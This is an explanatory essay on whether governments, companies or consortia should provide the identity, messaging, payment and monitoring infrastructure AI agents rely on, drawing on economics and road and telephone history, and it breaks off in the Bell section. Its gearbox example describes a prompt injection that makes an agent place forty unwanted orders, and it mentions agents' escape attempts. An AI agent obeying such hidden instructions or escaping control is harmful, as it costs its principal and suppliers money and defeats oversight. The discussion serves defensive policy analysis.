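# Public, private and consortium provision of the infrastructure AI agents depend on

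## Agent infrastructure and what it means to provide it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in the world, such as sending messages or buying goods, with little step-by-step direction. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with the person typing to it, an agent also deals with outsiders, for example by booking a seat on an airline's website or phoning a garage about a repair. Agents can also work from loose instructions, whereas conventional software needs exact ones. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal.

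People and companies that deal with someone else's agent need to know whom it acts for. They also need a way to exchange messages with it and take payment from it, and somewhere to turn if it does damage. Systems for all this already exist, from passports to card networks, but most were designed for dealing with humans. Governments, single companies or groups of companies acting together will have to adapt them or build new ones, and which of them does so affects who can watch what agents do, who can stop them and who pays for the harm.

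*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems *agent infrastructure*, defined as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that shape how agents deal with their surroundings. A protocol is a published set of rules for how two systems exchange messages. Training a model to refuse fraud does not count as infrastructure, because it changes the agent itself. The agent's memory and the cloud computers it runs on do not count either, because they only keep it working. The paper compares the distinction to road safety, where driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts affect everyone on the road. Laws also fall outside the definition, though infrastructure can make them easier to apply.

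The definition also includes systems that one company uses only for its own agents. These raise few questions about who should provide them, since the company can decide for itself. The debate over provision is about shared systems, meaning those outside any one agent that shape how agents deal with people, institutions and other agents.

### How much agents already do

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half the traffic reaching the sites on its network is now automated, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. For web pages alone, Cloudflare put the automated share of requests at 57.5% in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026).

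But much of this automated traffic comes from crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, rather than from agents. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear found in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that, among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for collecting AI training data.

Two figures for 2025 give a rough estimate of the agents' own share of page requests. AI bots other than Google's main crawler made an average of 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network, according to Cloudflare's review of that year. The security firm Human Security, whose data *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises, found that agents carrying out tasks in a browser made up about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.07% of page requests, or one in 1,400. The firms have different customers and count different things, so only the order of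 magnitude is at all reliable. The estimate may also be too low, because filters often miss agents that behave like people in a browser.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a Cloudflare figure showing that requests from agents have since risen by more than 1,700%. An eighteenfold increase from one in 1,400 page requests would still leave agents with little more than 1% of the total. The infrastructure question is pressing because that share is set to keep growing, and because a single agent with a bank card can do more damage than many crawlers that only read pages.

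### Three functions and four layers

Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure into three functions. The first is attribution, which ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or some other party. It consists of "identity binding", which links an agent to a legal person such as a company; certification, which lets others check claims about the agent; and agent IDs, which collect such information under one identifier. The second function is shaping agents' interactions. Tools for this include separate channels for agent traffic, ways for agents to talk to each other, "oversight layers" that let a person step in and reject an action, and "commitment devices" such as escrow that help enforce promises. The third is detecting and remedying harm through incident reports and "rollbacks", which undo what an agent has done.

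That sorting suits a researcher choosing what to invent. Grouping the pieces by the kind of institution that handles them is more useful for deciding who should supply them, because banks move money, standards bodies write message formats, and neither does much of the other's work. This grouping gives four layers.

| Layer | What it has to do | Pieces that Chan and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|
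| Identity | Show whom an agent acts for and what it may do | Identity binding, certification, agent IDs |
| Communication | Carry messages between agents, and between agents and online services | Agent channels, inter-agent communication |
| Payment | Move money, hold it until both sides perform, return it if they do not | Commitment devices such as escrow, rollbacks of transactions |
| Monitoring | Notice harm, stop it and report it | Oversight layers, incident reporting, rollbacks of other actions |

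The identity layer is almost the same as attribution in Chan and colleagues' scheme. Payment has no separate heading in their scheme and draws on two of their functions. Payment is a separate layer here because money already has its own operators, regulators and law.

### Ordering a machine part

A gearbox fails on a Tuesday at a packaging workshop with a dozen employees, and the usual dealer has no replacement in stock. The manager tells the firm's agent to find one for under €900 that can arrive by Friday. The agent finds one at a foreign supplier the workshop has never traded with.

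When the supplier's server receives a request, it has to work out who is asking. This is hard because servers mostly see an intermediary that hides the user behind it, a problem that Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) sets out to solve. The supplier would like to know that a real workshop is behind the request. It would also like proof that the workshop has authorised this agent to buy this sort of thing up to this price, since a genuine firm's agent can still overspend.

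Today the workshop would probably open an account on the supplier's site, or sign in with an account from a large company such as Google. Its bank has also checked its identity, as the law requires. But each of these records is useful mainly within the service that made it. A login token cannot link what one agent does at ten suppliers, and in 2025 Chan and colleagues knew of no comparable system for agents to authenticate each other. By August 2026 many protocols were in development, yet Hadfield and colleagues still judged that the infrastructure to "identify, track, and control today's agents" was lacking. They propose a registry, a maintained list that links identifiers to records about agents or their principals. The agent would show the supplier an identifier, like a number plate. The identifier means little by itself, but the supplier could ask the registry to confirm that a responsible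 legal person exists, and could request more information if the order were large.

Next, the agent has to specify the gear ratio and shaft diameter it needs, and the supplier has to answer in a form the agent can process. Today these messages travel mostly over the ordinary web, through a site or programming interface that the supplier pays for and that is built on open internet standards. Technology companies have begun to publish protocols specifically for agents.

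A web page built for people is risky for an agent because someone can hide text in it that the agent then obeys as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Chan and colleagues think a separate channel for agents would reduce the opportunity for such attacks but not eliminate it. It would also let the supplier block agents during an attack while human customers keep ordering.

The workshop then has to pay the €900. The supplier wants assurance that the workshop will not disown the purchase, and the workshop wants its money back if the gearbox never comes. Banks and card networks now provide this protection under financial regulation. Some of it fits the example poorly, since Chan and colleagues point to the federal law that lets American consumers dispute fraudulent card charges, and a workshop buying a gearbox is not a consumer. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook,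 told Osmonbekov that agents cannot yet participate fully in the online economy because payment and liability problems remain unsolved.

Monitoring matters when the order goes wrong. Suppose a catalogue page contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent order forty gearboxes, one from each of forty suppliers. Each order is under €900, so it passes the supplier's authorisation check, and each supplier sees only one ordinary sale. The bank sees forty payments and may freeze the account. The company that made the AI model can see the agent's output if the agent runs on the company's servers, but it can't see what happens at the suppliers. If the workshop runs the agent on its own machine, the company can't see the output either.

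Someone has to combine these partial views quickly enough to stop the orders and cancel them. At present, that job falls to whoever happens to notice. AI developers and cloud companies watch their own systems, and banks watch accounts. A few civil-society groups keep public databases of AI incidents, but Chan and colleagues found nothing that commits governments or the industry to respond to the reports. Tracing can succeed without a purpose-built system. Hadfield and colleagues note that investigators eventually traced a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to OpenAI's agents. They expect tracing to be harder when whoever deployed the agents has hidden their involvement.

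### The six tasks of provision

Even in this one small purchase, the infrastructure has a different supplier at each step, and often several at the same step. Labelling a system public or private hides this. Provision is better understood as six tasks: paying for the infrastructure, building it, owning it, running it, setting its rules and supervising it.

Different organizations could fund, build, own, operate, set the rules for and supervise the proposed registry. The money might come from taxes, a registration fee paid by workshops or a charge for each lookup by a supplier. The builder writes the software and may have no further role. The owner holds title to the records and could sell them. The operator answers suppliers' queries at any hour and removes agents whose principals can no longer be found. The rule-maker decides who may register, what proof they must provide and when the registry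 may reveal the name behind an identifier. The supervisor checks whether the operator follows those rules and can act if it does not.

Hadfield and colleagues assign some of these tasks and leave others open. They would have a third party run the registry. The rules could start from standards that industry adopts voluntarily, with no new law or government body. They do not say who would pay for the registry, own it or inspect it. A government agency could do all three without contradicting their plan, so it would be premature to call the plan private.

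Three models of provision recur in the debate, and each is a typical way of assigning the six tasks. In public provision, a government body or government-owned organisation does most of them. In private provision, a single company does most of them, subject to the same general law as any other business. A consortium is an organisation through which several members, often competitors, jointly own, fund or govern infrastructure. A provider need not do every task itself, so a ministry that hires a contractor to write its software is still providing publicly.

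The last column below adds a familiar hybrid, the yearly roadworthiness test for cars in Britain.

| Task | Public | Private | Consortium | British car test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Taxpayers, or users through public fees | Customers and investors | Members' dues, users' fees | Drivers, through a fee with a legal cap |
| Build | Public staff or contractors | The company | Members' engineers or contractors | Garages fit out their own test bays |
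| Own | The state or a state-owned body | The company | The members jointly | Garages own the bays, the state holds the test records |
| Run | A public agency | The company | The consortium's staff, or each member for its part | Mostly private garages |
| Set rules | Legislature or agency | The company | Members, by vote or consensus | Government |
| Supervise | Courts, auditors, legislature | Courts and general regulators | The members themselves, then courts and general regulators | A government agency |

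When a local garage tests a car, it uses a test it did not write, and it risks losing its authorisation if it softens that test for a good customer. The driver might well call the test private, though, because they deal only with a private business.

TRUSTe, which certified the privacy policies of websites, was also a private firm paid to check other people's compliance. According to Chan and colleagues, it often carried out no checks, and they cite evidence from the economist Benjamin Edelman that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. TRUSTe and the garages differ mainly in the last two rows of the grid. This does not prove that public rules and supervision explain the different results, since a worn brake is much easier to check than a privacy policy, but it suggests considering those rows before ownership.

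### Oversight, security and accountability

To compare the models one needs to say what good provision would look like. Three tests do most of the work in what follows.

Oversight is the ability of someone outside the operator both to see what happens on the infrastructure and to intervene. A regulator that receives quarterly reports but cannot suspend an agent has only the first ability. A public database of incidents that nobody has to act on also provides only the first.

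Security means that the infrastructure keeps working as intended when someone attacks it or part of it fails. For the workshop, this means that a thief cannot forge its identifier, alter the delivery address in transit or empty its account, and that the registry still works when one of its data centres loses power.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain, correct and pay for harm. It depends on attribution, because nobody can bring a claim against an unknown party, but attribution does not create the duty. Chan and colleagues make this point about identity binding. Knowing whose agent ordered the forty gearboxes, for example, does not settle whether the workshop, the AI developer or the owner of the poisoned web page should bear the cost.

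These tests are easy to confuse, especially the last two. Suppose one company runs the registry, and no one has ever forged an identifier or stolen a record. Its software then mistakenly flags the workshop's agent and removes it, and suppliers across Europe stop taking the agent's orders. The terms of service allow removal at any time without reasons and exclude liability for lost business. The registry is secure, but the company is unaccountable, or at least the workshop can't reach anyone who can overrule it before Friday.

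Card payments show the opposite combination. The system is far from secure, since thieves routinely steal card numbers, but an American consumer who spots a fraudulent charge has a legal right to dispute it, and an identifiable institution has to deal with the claim.

Oversight can also exist without accountability. A government might be able to see everything the registry does and close it down, yet owe the workshop nothing and not require anyone else to compensate it.

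Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. A registry that logs every dealing of every agent gives investigators a detailed record, but Chan and colleagues warn that a leak of such logs would show attackers which agents are worth targeting. Hadfield and colleagues suggest lodging sensitive records with a neutral third party, which would release them only under due process of law after an agent had caused harm. That would protect the workshop's trade secrets, but it would also delay anyone trying to find out the same day whose agent keeps ordering gearboxes.

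## When private firms have reason to build shared systems

A company will build a registry if it can collect enough of the benefit to cover its costs. How much it can collect depends on who gains from the registry, whether the company can turn away those who do not pay, and how easily customers can leave.

### Goods, externalities and lock-in

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop people who don't pay from using it. A published warning about a new prompt injection attack is a public good because every developer can act on it without using it up, and its author cannot charge for it once it is on the open web.

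"Public" here describes the good, not its supplier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that much infrastructure is not a public good, since a toll booth can keep drivers off a road. A good that is non-rival but excludable is a club good. The registry in the gearbox example would be one if only suppliers who paid could use it. Excluding people is often a choice. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* gives the textbook itself as an example, since its publisher could keep readers out but leaves it open. A company that writes a messaging protocol can likewise charge for it or give it away.

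An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If the workshop saves money by buying an agent with no defence against hidden instructions, forty suppliers may end up packing gearboxes that nobody wants. Neither the workshop nor the agent's developer has to account for the suppliers' losses when they agree on a price.

A system has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. For example, a firm has much more reason to support a messaging protocol that ten thousand suppliers accept than one that a single supplier accepts. A natural monopoly is a market that one provider can serve more cheaply than two or more. Registries may come close to this, because checking principals and defending the records are expensive, while answering one more query costs almost nothing. A second registry would mostly duplicate the first one's costs.

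Lock-in means that users stay with a system because they would lose too much by leaving. Suppose the workshop's agent has earned a good reputation over 200 purchases on one company's platform and cannot take that record elsewhere. A rival platform would have to be far better for the workshop to switch and rebuild that reputation from scratch.

Network effects and lock-in make companies more eager to build shared systems, because the first to build one may keep its customers for years. The same forces leave those customers with little protection if the service gets worse. A company's eagerness to build a system is therefore poor evidence that it will run the system well.

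### An incident database with five possible funders

Suppose a shared database of incidents involving agents would cost €10 million, and five AI developers could use it to fix their own products. The table gives three invented sets of gains.

| Gain to developers | Developers' total | Gain to the public | Who has reason to get it built |
|---|---|---|---|
| €12 million to one, nothing to the others | €12 million | None | The one developer |
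| €3 million each | €15 million | None | A consortium |
| €1.5 million each | €7.5 million | €20 million | A government, by paying or by ordering others to pay |

A developer that gains €12 million from the database needs no partners, because it nets €2 million even if everyone else uses it free. It also gets to decide what counts as an incident, which matters if its own agents cause many of them.

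A developer that gains €3 million from a shared system won't spend €10 million to build it alone. If five developers split the cost equally, each would pay €2 million and come out €1 million ahead, but each would do better still if the others paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with two people, Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100 when it costs 150. Each gains 25 if they split the bill, but if Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

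The five developers have better odds, because four of them can cover the cost without the fifth. Each would pay €2.5 million for a gain of €3 million. Three developers could not cover the cost this way. The four would resent the fifth but have no good way to punish it. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that contributors who withdraw in protest harm their own interests.

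A consortium can avoid this by making the database a club good, open only to developers that pay. It then loses incident reports from the developers it excludes, and it may also shut out independent researchers.

If each developer gains €1.5 million, even perfect cooperation is not enough, because together they would pay €10 million for €7.5 million of benefit. Society as a whole would still gain €27.5 million. A government could make the project worthwhile for the developers without paying the entire bill. If taxpayers put in €3 million, each developer's share falls to €1.4 million, slightly less than it gains. The government could instead order the five to pay €2 million each, which would leave each of them €0.5 million worse off. In either case, who would own and run the database would still have to be decided.

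In practice, officials would not have the figures in this table, because they cannot observe how much people would pay for a public good. People who expect a bill also have reason to understate that amount. Developers that gain €3 million each, for example, could claim to gain only €1 million each and collect a €5 million subsidy for a database they might have built anyway.

### Ownership when the contract is incomplete

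A government that pays for a service can run the service itself or hire a company to run it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Proper Scope of Government* that this choice matters because contracts are incomplete. If a contract could cover every eventuality, the choice would not matter, because the government could give an employee and a contractor the same instructions. In practice, whoever owns the facility decides what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover.

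In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, or into improving quality. The contract cannot specify either kind of change in advance. Once the manager has an idea, the manager and the government renegotiate and split equally any gains that require them both to agree.

Let *c*(*e*) be the money that effort *e* on cost-cutting saves, and *b*(*e*) the value of the quality lost as a result. Let *β*(*i*) be the value of the quality improvements that come from effort *i*, after their own costs. A prime marks the gain or loss from one more unit of effort, and each unit costs the manager 1. Finally, *λ* is the share of the gains, between 0 and 1, that a government owner cannot obtain without this particular manager. The manager keeps adding effort until these conditions hold:

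| | Cost-cutting | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′ − *b*′ = 1 | *β*′ = 1 |
| Private owner | *c*′ = 1 | ½ *β*′ = 1 |
| Public owner | (*λ*/2)(*c*′ − *b*′) = 1 | (*λ*/2) *β*′ = 1 |

A private owner keeps every euro saved and bears none of the loss in quality, so the owner ignores *b* and cuts costs too much. The owner also does too little to improve quality, because the government has to agree to pay for any improvement and the owner gets only half its value.

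A public employee needs the government's approval to cut costs or improve quality, so the government can weigh any loss of quality against the savings from a proposed cut. But the employee receives at most half the gain from any idea, and less if a replacement could carry it out. Public employees therefore put too little effort into both.

In the model, costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower. Public ownership is better when cost-cutting destroys almost as much value as it saves, and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason as contractors to make them.

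Hart and colleagues apply this mainly to American prisons. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, largely because they paid guards less. The company running one detention centre in New Jersey hired former warehouse guards without breaking its contract. In a fifteen-month comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries and two state prisons reported 21 and 51, though the prisons may have counted differently. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is thin. Alexander Volokh thinks the comparative studies give reason to be "cautiously pleased" with private prisons. The reasoning about gaps in contracts could still be right even if prisons are a poor example of it.

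Suppose a government hires a company to watch for harmful agents and freeze them. The contract can require staff around the clock and a response within ten minutes of every alarm, but it is much harder to specify how long an analyst should study an odd pattern before dismissing it. The company can save its analysts' time and meet the ten-minute target more easily by raising the threshold for an alarm. The resulting harm falls on strangers, perhaps years later, and could be many times greater than the company's saving. Hart and colleagues leave this case out of their model, and it would strengthen the argument for public ownership.

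Competition would do little to correct this. Hart and colleagues expect it to work well for schools, where parents can judge what they get, and less well for hospitals, where patients often cannot tell that someone has skimped on their care. People who rely on a monitoring service are more like the patients, because a month without reported problems may mean either that there were none or that nobody checked.

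But public ownership also has a weakness here, because a monitoring service has to keep up with agents that change from month to month and, in the model, public employees have little reason to improve it. Dividing the service between a public body and private companies might help. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because a buyer can specify how a weapon should perform. A public body could similarly stage incidents to test detection software from competing companies, buy the best, and keep control of staffing and alarm thresholds.

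The model suggests that a messaging protocol should be provided privately. Any user can check whether a message arrived intact, so a company soon loses customers if it skimps on reliable delivery, and it can attract new ones with better features. This depends on users being able to leave. Once thousands of suppliers rely on one company's protocol, the company can let the service decline, or favour its own agents, without losing many of those suppliers.

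Hart and colleagues also consider dishonest politicians. Those who take bribes tend to privatise too much, because a private owner can afford a larger bribe than a public manager who might be replaced. Those who reward supporters with jobs tend to keep too much in government hands.

Their reasoning also applies to consortia, which they do not consider. Consortium members that use the infrastructure they own bear part of the damage when they cut costs. In the last row of the database example, the developers receive €7.5 million of the €27.5 million in benefits, so they would bear about 27% of any damage that reduced everyone's benefits proportionally. The consortium therefore has better incentives than a contractor, which would bear none of the damage, but it would still ignore most of the harm.

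### Chan's argument for private provision

The best-known case for leaving most agent infrastructure to companies comes from Alan Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. GovAI, as the centre is known, dates the post to 1 July 2025, so seventeen months of events now bear on it. The argument has five steps:

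1. Companies build what makes their products more useful to customers.
2. Customers want agents that they can control and that can deal with websites and other agents, so companies will build tools for both.
3. Few customers choose an agent for its effect on the stability of the whole system, so companies have much less reason to build tools against systemic risk.
4. Only governments can open their own systems for checking official IDs, so they should do that.
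5. Governments should watch how the rest of the infrastructure performs and act if evidence of failure appears.

Developers have the strongest incentive to serve customers when they build tools for controlling an agent, such as spending limits, previews of the agent's next action and undo functions. The customer who pays for the agent benefits from these tools, so the developer can recover their cost in the price. Even so, the most profitable design may not be the one that serves customers best. Chan mentions default spending limits that are too high and undo functions that are hard to find, and concedes that large platforms may respond slowly to incentives because of inertia.

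Tools for dealing with other agents need agreement between companies, which Chan expects internet standards bodies to help them reach. Much of this has held up. Hadfield and colleagues found that, by August 2026, existing and proposed standards supported narrow, revocable delegation of authority to an agent and payments backed by proof of what the user intended. They also found that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents transact and do not address the danger of a rogue agent amassing money. Companies had built what helps a sale go through, as Chan's argument predicts, though safeguards against that danger may simply be harder to build and take longer.

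Private incentives support only some uses of agent IDs. An ID reassures suppliers, which makes an agent more useful, so companies have reason to provide one. It also helps victims trace an attacker, but an agent can break into a server without first winning its operator's trust. In the registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose, verification is optional and a supplier may ignore identity. Such a registry would make honest trade easier but could leave some of the worst cases untraced.

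Chan illustrates systemic risk with several businesses that use the same company's agent to manage their inventory. An attacker could hijack all of their agents with one hidden instruction on a supplier's website. Possible defences include pooling anonymised data across companies and adding circuit breakers, which automatically pause activity when danger signs appear. In finance, American authorities introduced standard circuit breakers and a council to monitor system-wide risk only after crashes.

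Companies have some incentive to build such defences, though a weak one, because one company's disaster can hurt the whole industry's reputation. The leading AI companies already have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some measures would also take little effort. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers regularly publish "model deployment cards" on how their models behave in use, including attempts to escape control, and note that developers already hold most of the data. But the first developer to publish its models' escape attempts may look worse than rivals that publish nothing, so it could lose by publishing even if doing so took very little effort.

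The recommendation on official IDs is the hardest to dispute. A private contractor can build the software an agent uses to present a company's ID, but only the government that issued the ID can give others a reliable way to check it. Chan expects this to be fairly cheap where digital ID systems exist. Elsewhere, a government would have to create one first, which is a much larger job.

Watching everything else requires officials to know what they are looking for. Chan wants consumer agencies to test new agents, cybersecurity agencies to help find weaknesses and statistical agencies to measure adoption. Chan expects companies to improve security after incidents, and cites their part in spreading HTTPS, the encryption that protects web traffic. The post leaves to future work what evidence would justify stronger intervention. Without that standard, one government following its advice might be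 reassured that investigators traced the agents in the Hugging Face breach, while another might be alarmed that nothing stopped them.

### Acting early and acting late

Waiting for evidence also makes a technology harder to control. The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can control a technology while it is young but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason, which is that people adapt to the technology and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct later attempts to control it. For example, suppliers that have paid to support one company's protocol might join that company in fighting a rule that replaced it.

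Chan concludes that governments should watch for companies that lock users in by making their systems incompatible with others. A serious problem with this is that the clearest evidence of lock-in appears only when users who want to leave cannot, and by then a remedy is expensive.

Early rules risk locking in the wrong design. The Cold Takes blog post *How major governments can help with the most important century* expresses unease about most ways governments could get involved in AI now, since people still know very little about the situations that will matter most. An agent ID law modelled on car registration, for example, would treat each agent as a single, lasting thing. But agents can be copied, split into versions and merged, and Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. A registry with one permanent number per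 agent might be out of date by the time it opened, yet suppliers and police would already have built their own systems around it.

A third course could follow Collingridge's own remedies, which include keeping options open, preferring technologies that are easy to correct and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Genus and Stirling explain that a system of many small units leaves more options open than one that depends on a few very large units. A government could let companies choose the protocol but require platforms to let the workshop take its agent's reputation to a rival platform. It could also recognise several registries, as long as they answered queries in a common format.

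Such rules have drawbacks, since a tool for exporting records gives thieves another target and a common format can become outdated. But officials can write them without knowing which design is best, and the rules help most before lock-in occurs. Chan partly agrees, accepting that bringing companies together to develop standards could be worthwhile even if private infrastructure is likely to be good enough.

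### The case for public provision

Some advocates want governments to do much more than correct companies' failures. Many use the term *digital public infrastructure* for shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payment, that serve a whole society under public rules. They disagree about which tasks the state should take on.

Plurality's *Policy* sets out a vision for a decade from now in which money from governments and charities is "the primary source of financial support for fundamental digital protocols". Civil-society groups and standards bodies, rather than governments, would do most of the development, working across borders. This arrangement suits protocols whose benefits are spread too widely for any company to charge for them.

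A January 2026 article in the South Asian Herald gives the state a larger role. It calls for "Digital Public Intelligence", a new layer of digital public infrastructure that "puts AI agents to work inside government while keeping them in check". The checks include audits, a right to appeal, human override and the ability to opt out. Governments would first try agents in public test environments and document what each one saw, used and decided. The workshop had no right to appeal when a private registry wrongly removed its agent, though a law could require private registries to offer one.

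The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025), first published in Futurepolis, is mainly about publicly owned AI models and data centres, but its reasoning applies more widely. It argues that digital services become infrastructure faster than government can respond, so the old pattern of stepping in later works badly. It also argues that regulation can restrain a private company from doing harm but can't force it to do good. The article compares public AI to a public utility and to a post office, which still serves places that private couriers abandon.

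That last claim goes too far, because a licence can oblige a private company to serve every region at a set price. The claim is more convincing for duties that nobody can write down precisely enough to enforce, such as vigilance in a monitoring service. In Hart and colleagues' model, these are the duties that make public ownership attractive.

It is unclear whether governments would pay for agent infrastructure. The World Economic Forum article cites a reported European Union investment of $56 million in an open AI model, less than a tenth of what the French company Mistral had raised in one funding round. That comparison is probably too pessimistic here, because running a registry or publishing a protocol doesn't require training a large model.

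Governments may be shorter of technical skill than of money. Chan warns that they may lack the technical capacity to build infrastructure, that lobbying could make what they build less effective, and that people may refuse to use it for fear of surveillance or censorship. In a survey of 185 officials that GovAI reported in October 2026, most government workers used AI daily for routine tasks, but distrust of its accuracy and security held back broader use. This is only indirect evidence about governments' capacity to build infrastructure, since using a chatbot and running a registry take different skills.

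Ballesteros (2025), in *Learning as infrastructure*, argues that the public sector has suffered from being late in every earlier wave of technology. When government services first went online, most administrations digitised their paper forms instead of redesigning the services. If Ballesteros is right, governments lack capacity partly because they waited, and a government that only watches private infrastructure will be poorly prepared to replace it. More skill would not remove the fear of surveillance, however. A state registry that reliably recorded every supplier the workshop's agent dealt with would give the workshop more to worry about than an unreliable one.

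## Roads and telephone networks as precedents

The arguments for private and public provision both rest on predictions, because the infrastructure for AI agents barely exists yet. Britain and the United States tried several ways of providing roads and telephone networks, and economic historians have measured some of the results.

### Turnpike trusts

In seventeenth-century England, each parish maintained the roads that ran through it, using its residents' labour and later a local property tax. Parishes could not charge tolls, so residents had to repair, or fund repairs to, roads damaged by wagons passing through to London, and they had little reason to build better roads for this traffic.

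Parliament's remedy was the turnpike trust. As the economic historian Dan Bogart explains in *Did Turnpike Trusts Increase Transportation Investment in Eighteenth-Century England?* (2005), an Act of Parliament moved control of a road from the parishes to trustees, who were local landowners and merchants. The trustees borrowed money to improve the road and charged tolls. By the 1830s about a thousand trusts ran some 20,000 miles of road.

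Each trust had something close to a local monopoly. To prevent abuses, Parliament set maximum tolls and barred trustees from earning profits, according to Bogart (2004). It also required trustees to own property, which might bring in more income if transport became cheaper. A trustee could still make money by selling materials to the trust or lending to it.

The trusts seem to have worked. Bogart found that they increased total spending on roads rather than replacing what parishes would have spent. Real freight charges fell by 40% over the period and passenger travel times by 60%, though the trusts were only one cause. In *Turnpike trusts and the transportation revolution in 18th century England* (2005), Bogart estimates that the trusts saved the country at least 0.5% of national income. More recent research using travellers' diaries, described in the University of Cambridge's *Fixing the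 roads*, also found that turnpikes greatly improved travel.

Landowners gained the most visibly. *Turnpike trusts and property income* (Bogart, 2009) reports that trusts raised property income in their areas by at least 20%, which helps explain why people ran trusts that could not pay them a profit. Similarly, companies that make agents or sell goods to them could gain from a non-profit registry that made trade easier, so a consortium of them might fund one. The consortium would have the same conflict of interest as the trustees, since a member that also sold computing to the registry would profit from high running costs.

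From the 1830s railways took away the trusts' long-distance traffic, toll income fell, and many trusts could not repay their debts. Parliament wound the trusts up over the following decades, and the last closed in 1895. An 1888 Act had already made county councils responsible for main roads. Motor traffic soon recreated the parishes' problem on a larger scale, because each county was maintaining roads for drivers from elsewhere. In 1937 the Ministry of Transport took over about 4,500 miles of trunk road.

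The English state took over its main roads partly as a rescue. A registry that borrowed against future lookup fees could need rescuing much sooner, because agents can move to a new protocol faster than freight moved to the railways. The mismatch between who pays and who benefits would also be wider, because a government can make a whole country pay for a road that the whole country uses, but many suppliers using a national registry would be abroad.

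### The Interstate programme

The United States paid for its main highways without charging tolls on most of them. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorised $25 billion over thirteen years for a 41,000-mile network. President Eisenhower insisted that the programme pay for itself, according to Linda Hall Library's *Ribbons Across the Land*, so Congress put fuel and vehicle taxes into a Highway Trust Fund. The fund covered 90% of construction costs. The states paid the other 10% and coordinated the building within their borders.

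Politicians overspent the money even though it was earmarked. *The First Time the Highway Trust Fund Went Broke* (Eno Center for Transportation, 2019) recounts how a 1958 Act made the fund's spending unsustainable, and how a bailout and a higher petrol tax followed in 1959.

A similar fund could suit the agent registry in the gearbox example. If the supplier had to pay for every lookup, it might skip the check on a small order, even though one more lookup costs the registry almost nothing. A yearly levy on AI developers would let suppliers check every agent for free. The levy would be harder to collect than a fuel tax, because drivers mostly buy fuel where they drive, while the workshop's agent can run on a server in another country. It would therefore have to fall on something harder to move, such as sales to local customers.

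### The toll lanes on California's SR-91

In the late 1980s California was short of money for roads, and State Route 91, a commuter freeway southeast of Los Angeles, needed more capacity. The state let a private company build four toll lanes in the middle of the freeway. The company financed the $135 million project, transferred ownership of the lanes to the state and kept the right to operate them for 35 years, according to the Federal Highway Administration. The company set the tolls, but the contract capped its rate of return.

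The contract also barred the state from adding capacity to the free lanes alongside. Private operators had argued that better free roads would take away their customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. Set to Buy Tollway Along 91*. The clause covered 30 miles of the route, and a fact sheet from the Orange County Transportation Authority (OCTA, 2024), which now operates the road, describes a protection zone of 1.5 miles on each side.

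The lanes opened in December 1995. As traffic grew, a dispute arose over the clause, and in January 2003 OCTA bought the operating rights for $207.5 million to eliminate the clause. The state then added a lane in each direction to the free road, and OCTA dropped tolls for cars with three or more people at most times, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

OCTA paid $72.5 million more for the lanes than they had cost to build. The bad clause accounts for only part of that difference, because OCTA also got the toll income. The private company deserves some credit for building lanes that the state could not afford, with all-electronic tolls that varied with congestion. OCTA has kept them as toll lanes, and drivers had made about 397 million trips on them by December 2025.

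In Hart and colleagues' model, the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. On SR-91, the state owned both the toll lanes and the free lanes but had signed away the most important decision, and the contract had no workable procedure for revisiting it when traffic exceeded the road's capacity. Anyone assessing a contract for agent infrastructure should therefore check who can change its terms, as well as who owns the servers.

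If a government hired a company to run a registry and promised not to support another for 35 years, that promise could do more damage than the one on SR-91. A second freeway costs about as much as the first, with or without such a promise, but registry software is cheap to copy, so the promise might be the main barrier to competition. A shorter term, a buyout price agreed at the start and an exception for security would all help. A rival would still have to persuade thousands of suppliers to switch, and telephone networks are a better precedent for that problem than roads.

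### The Bell system

Alexander Graham Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered the business, many in places the Bell company had neglected, and by 1907 they had close to half of America's roughly six million telephones.

Bell refused to connect competing companies to its network. In a town with two networks, a shop that wanted to be reachable by everyone had to rent two telephones. This was wasteful, but the historian Milton Mueller has argued that the separation made the telephone spread faster, because each company hurried to sign up more people when its customers couldn't call those on the other network.

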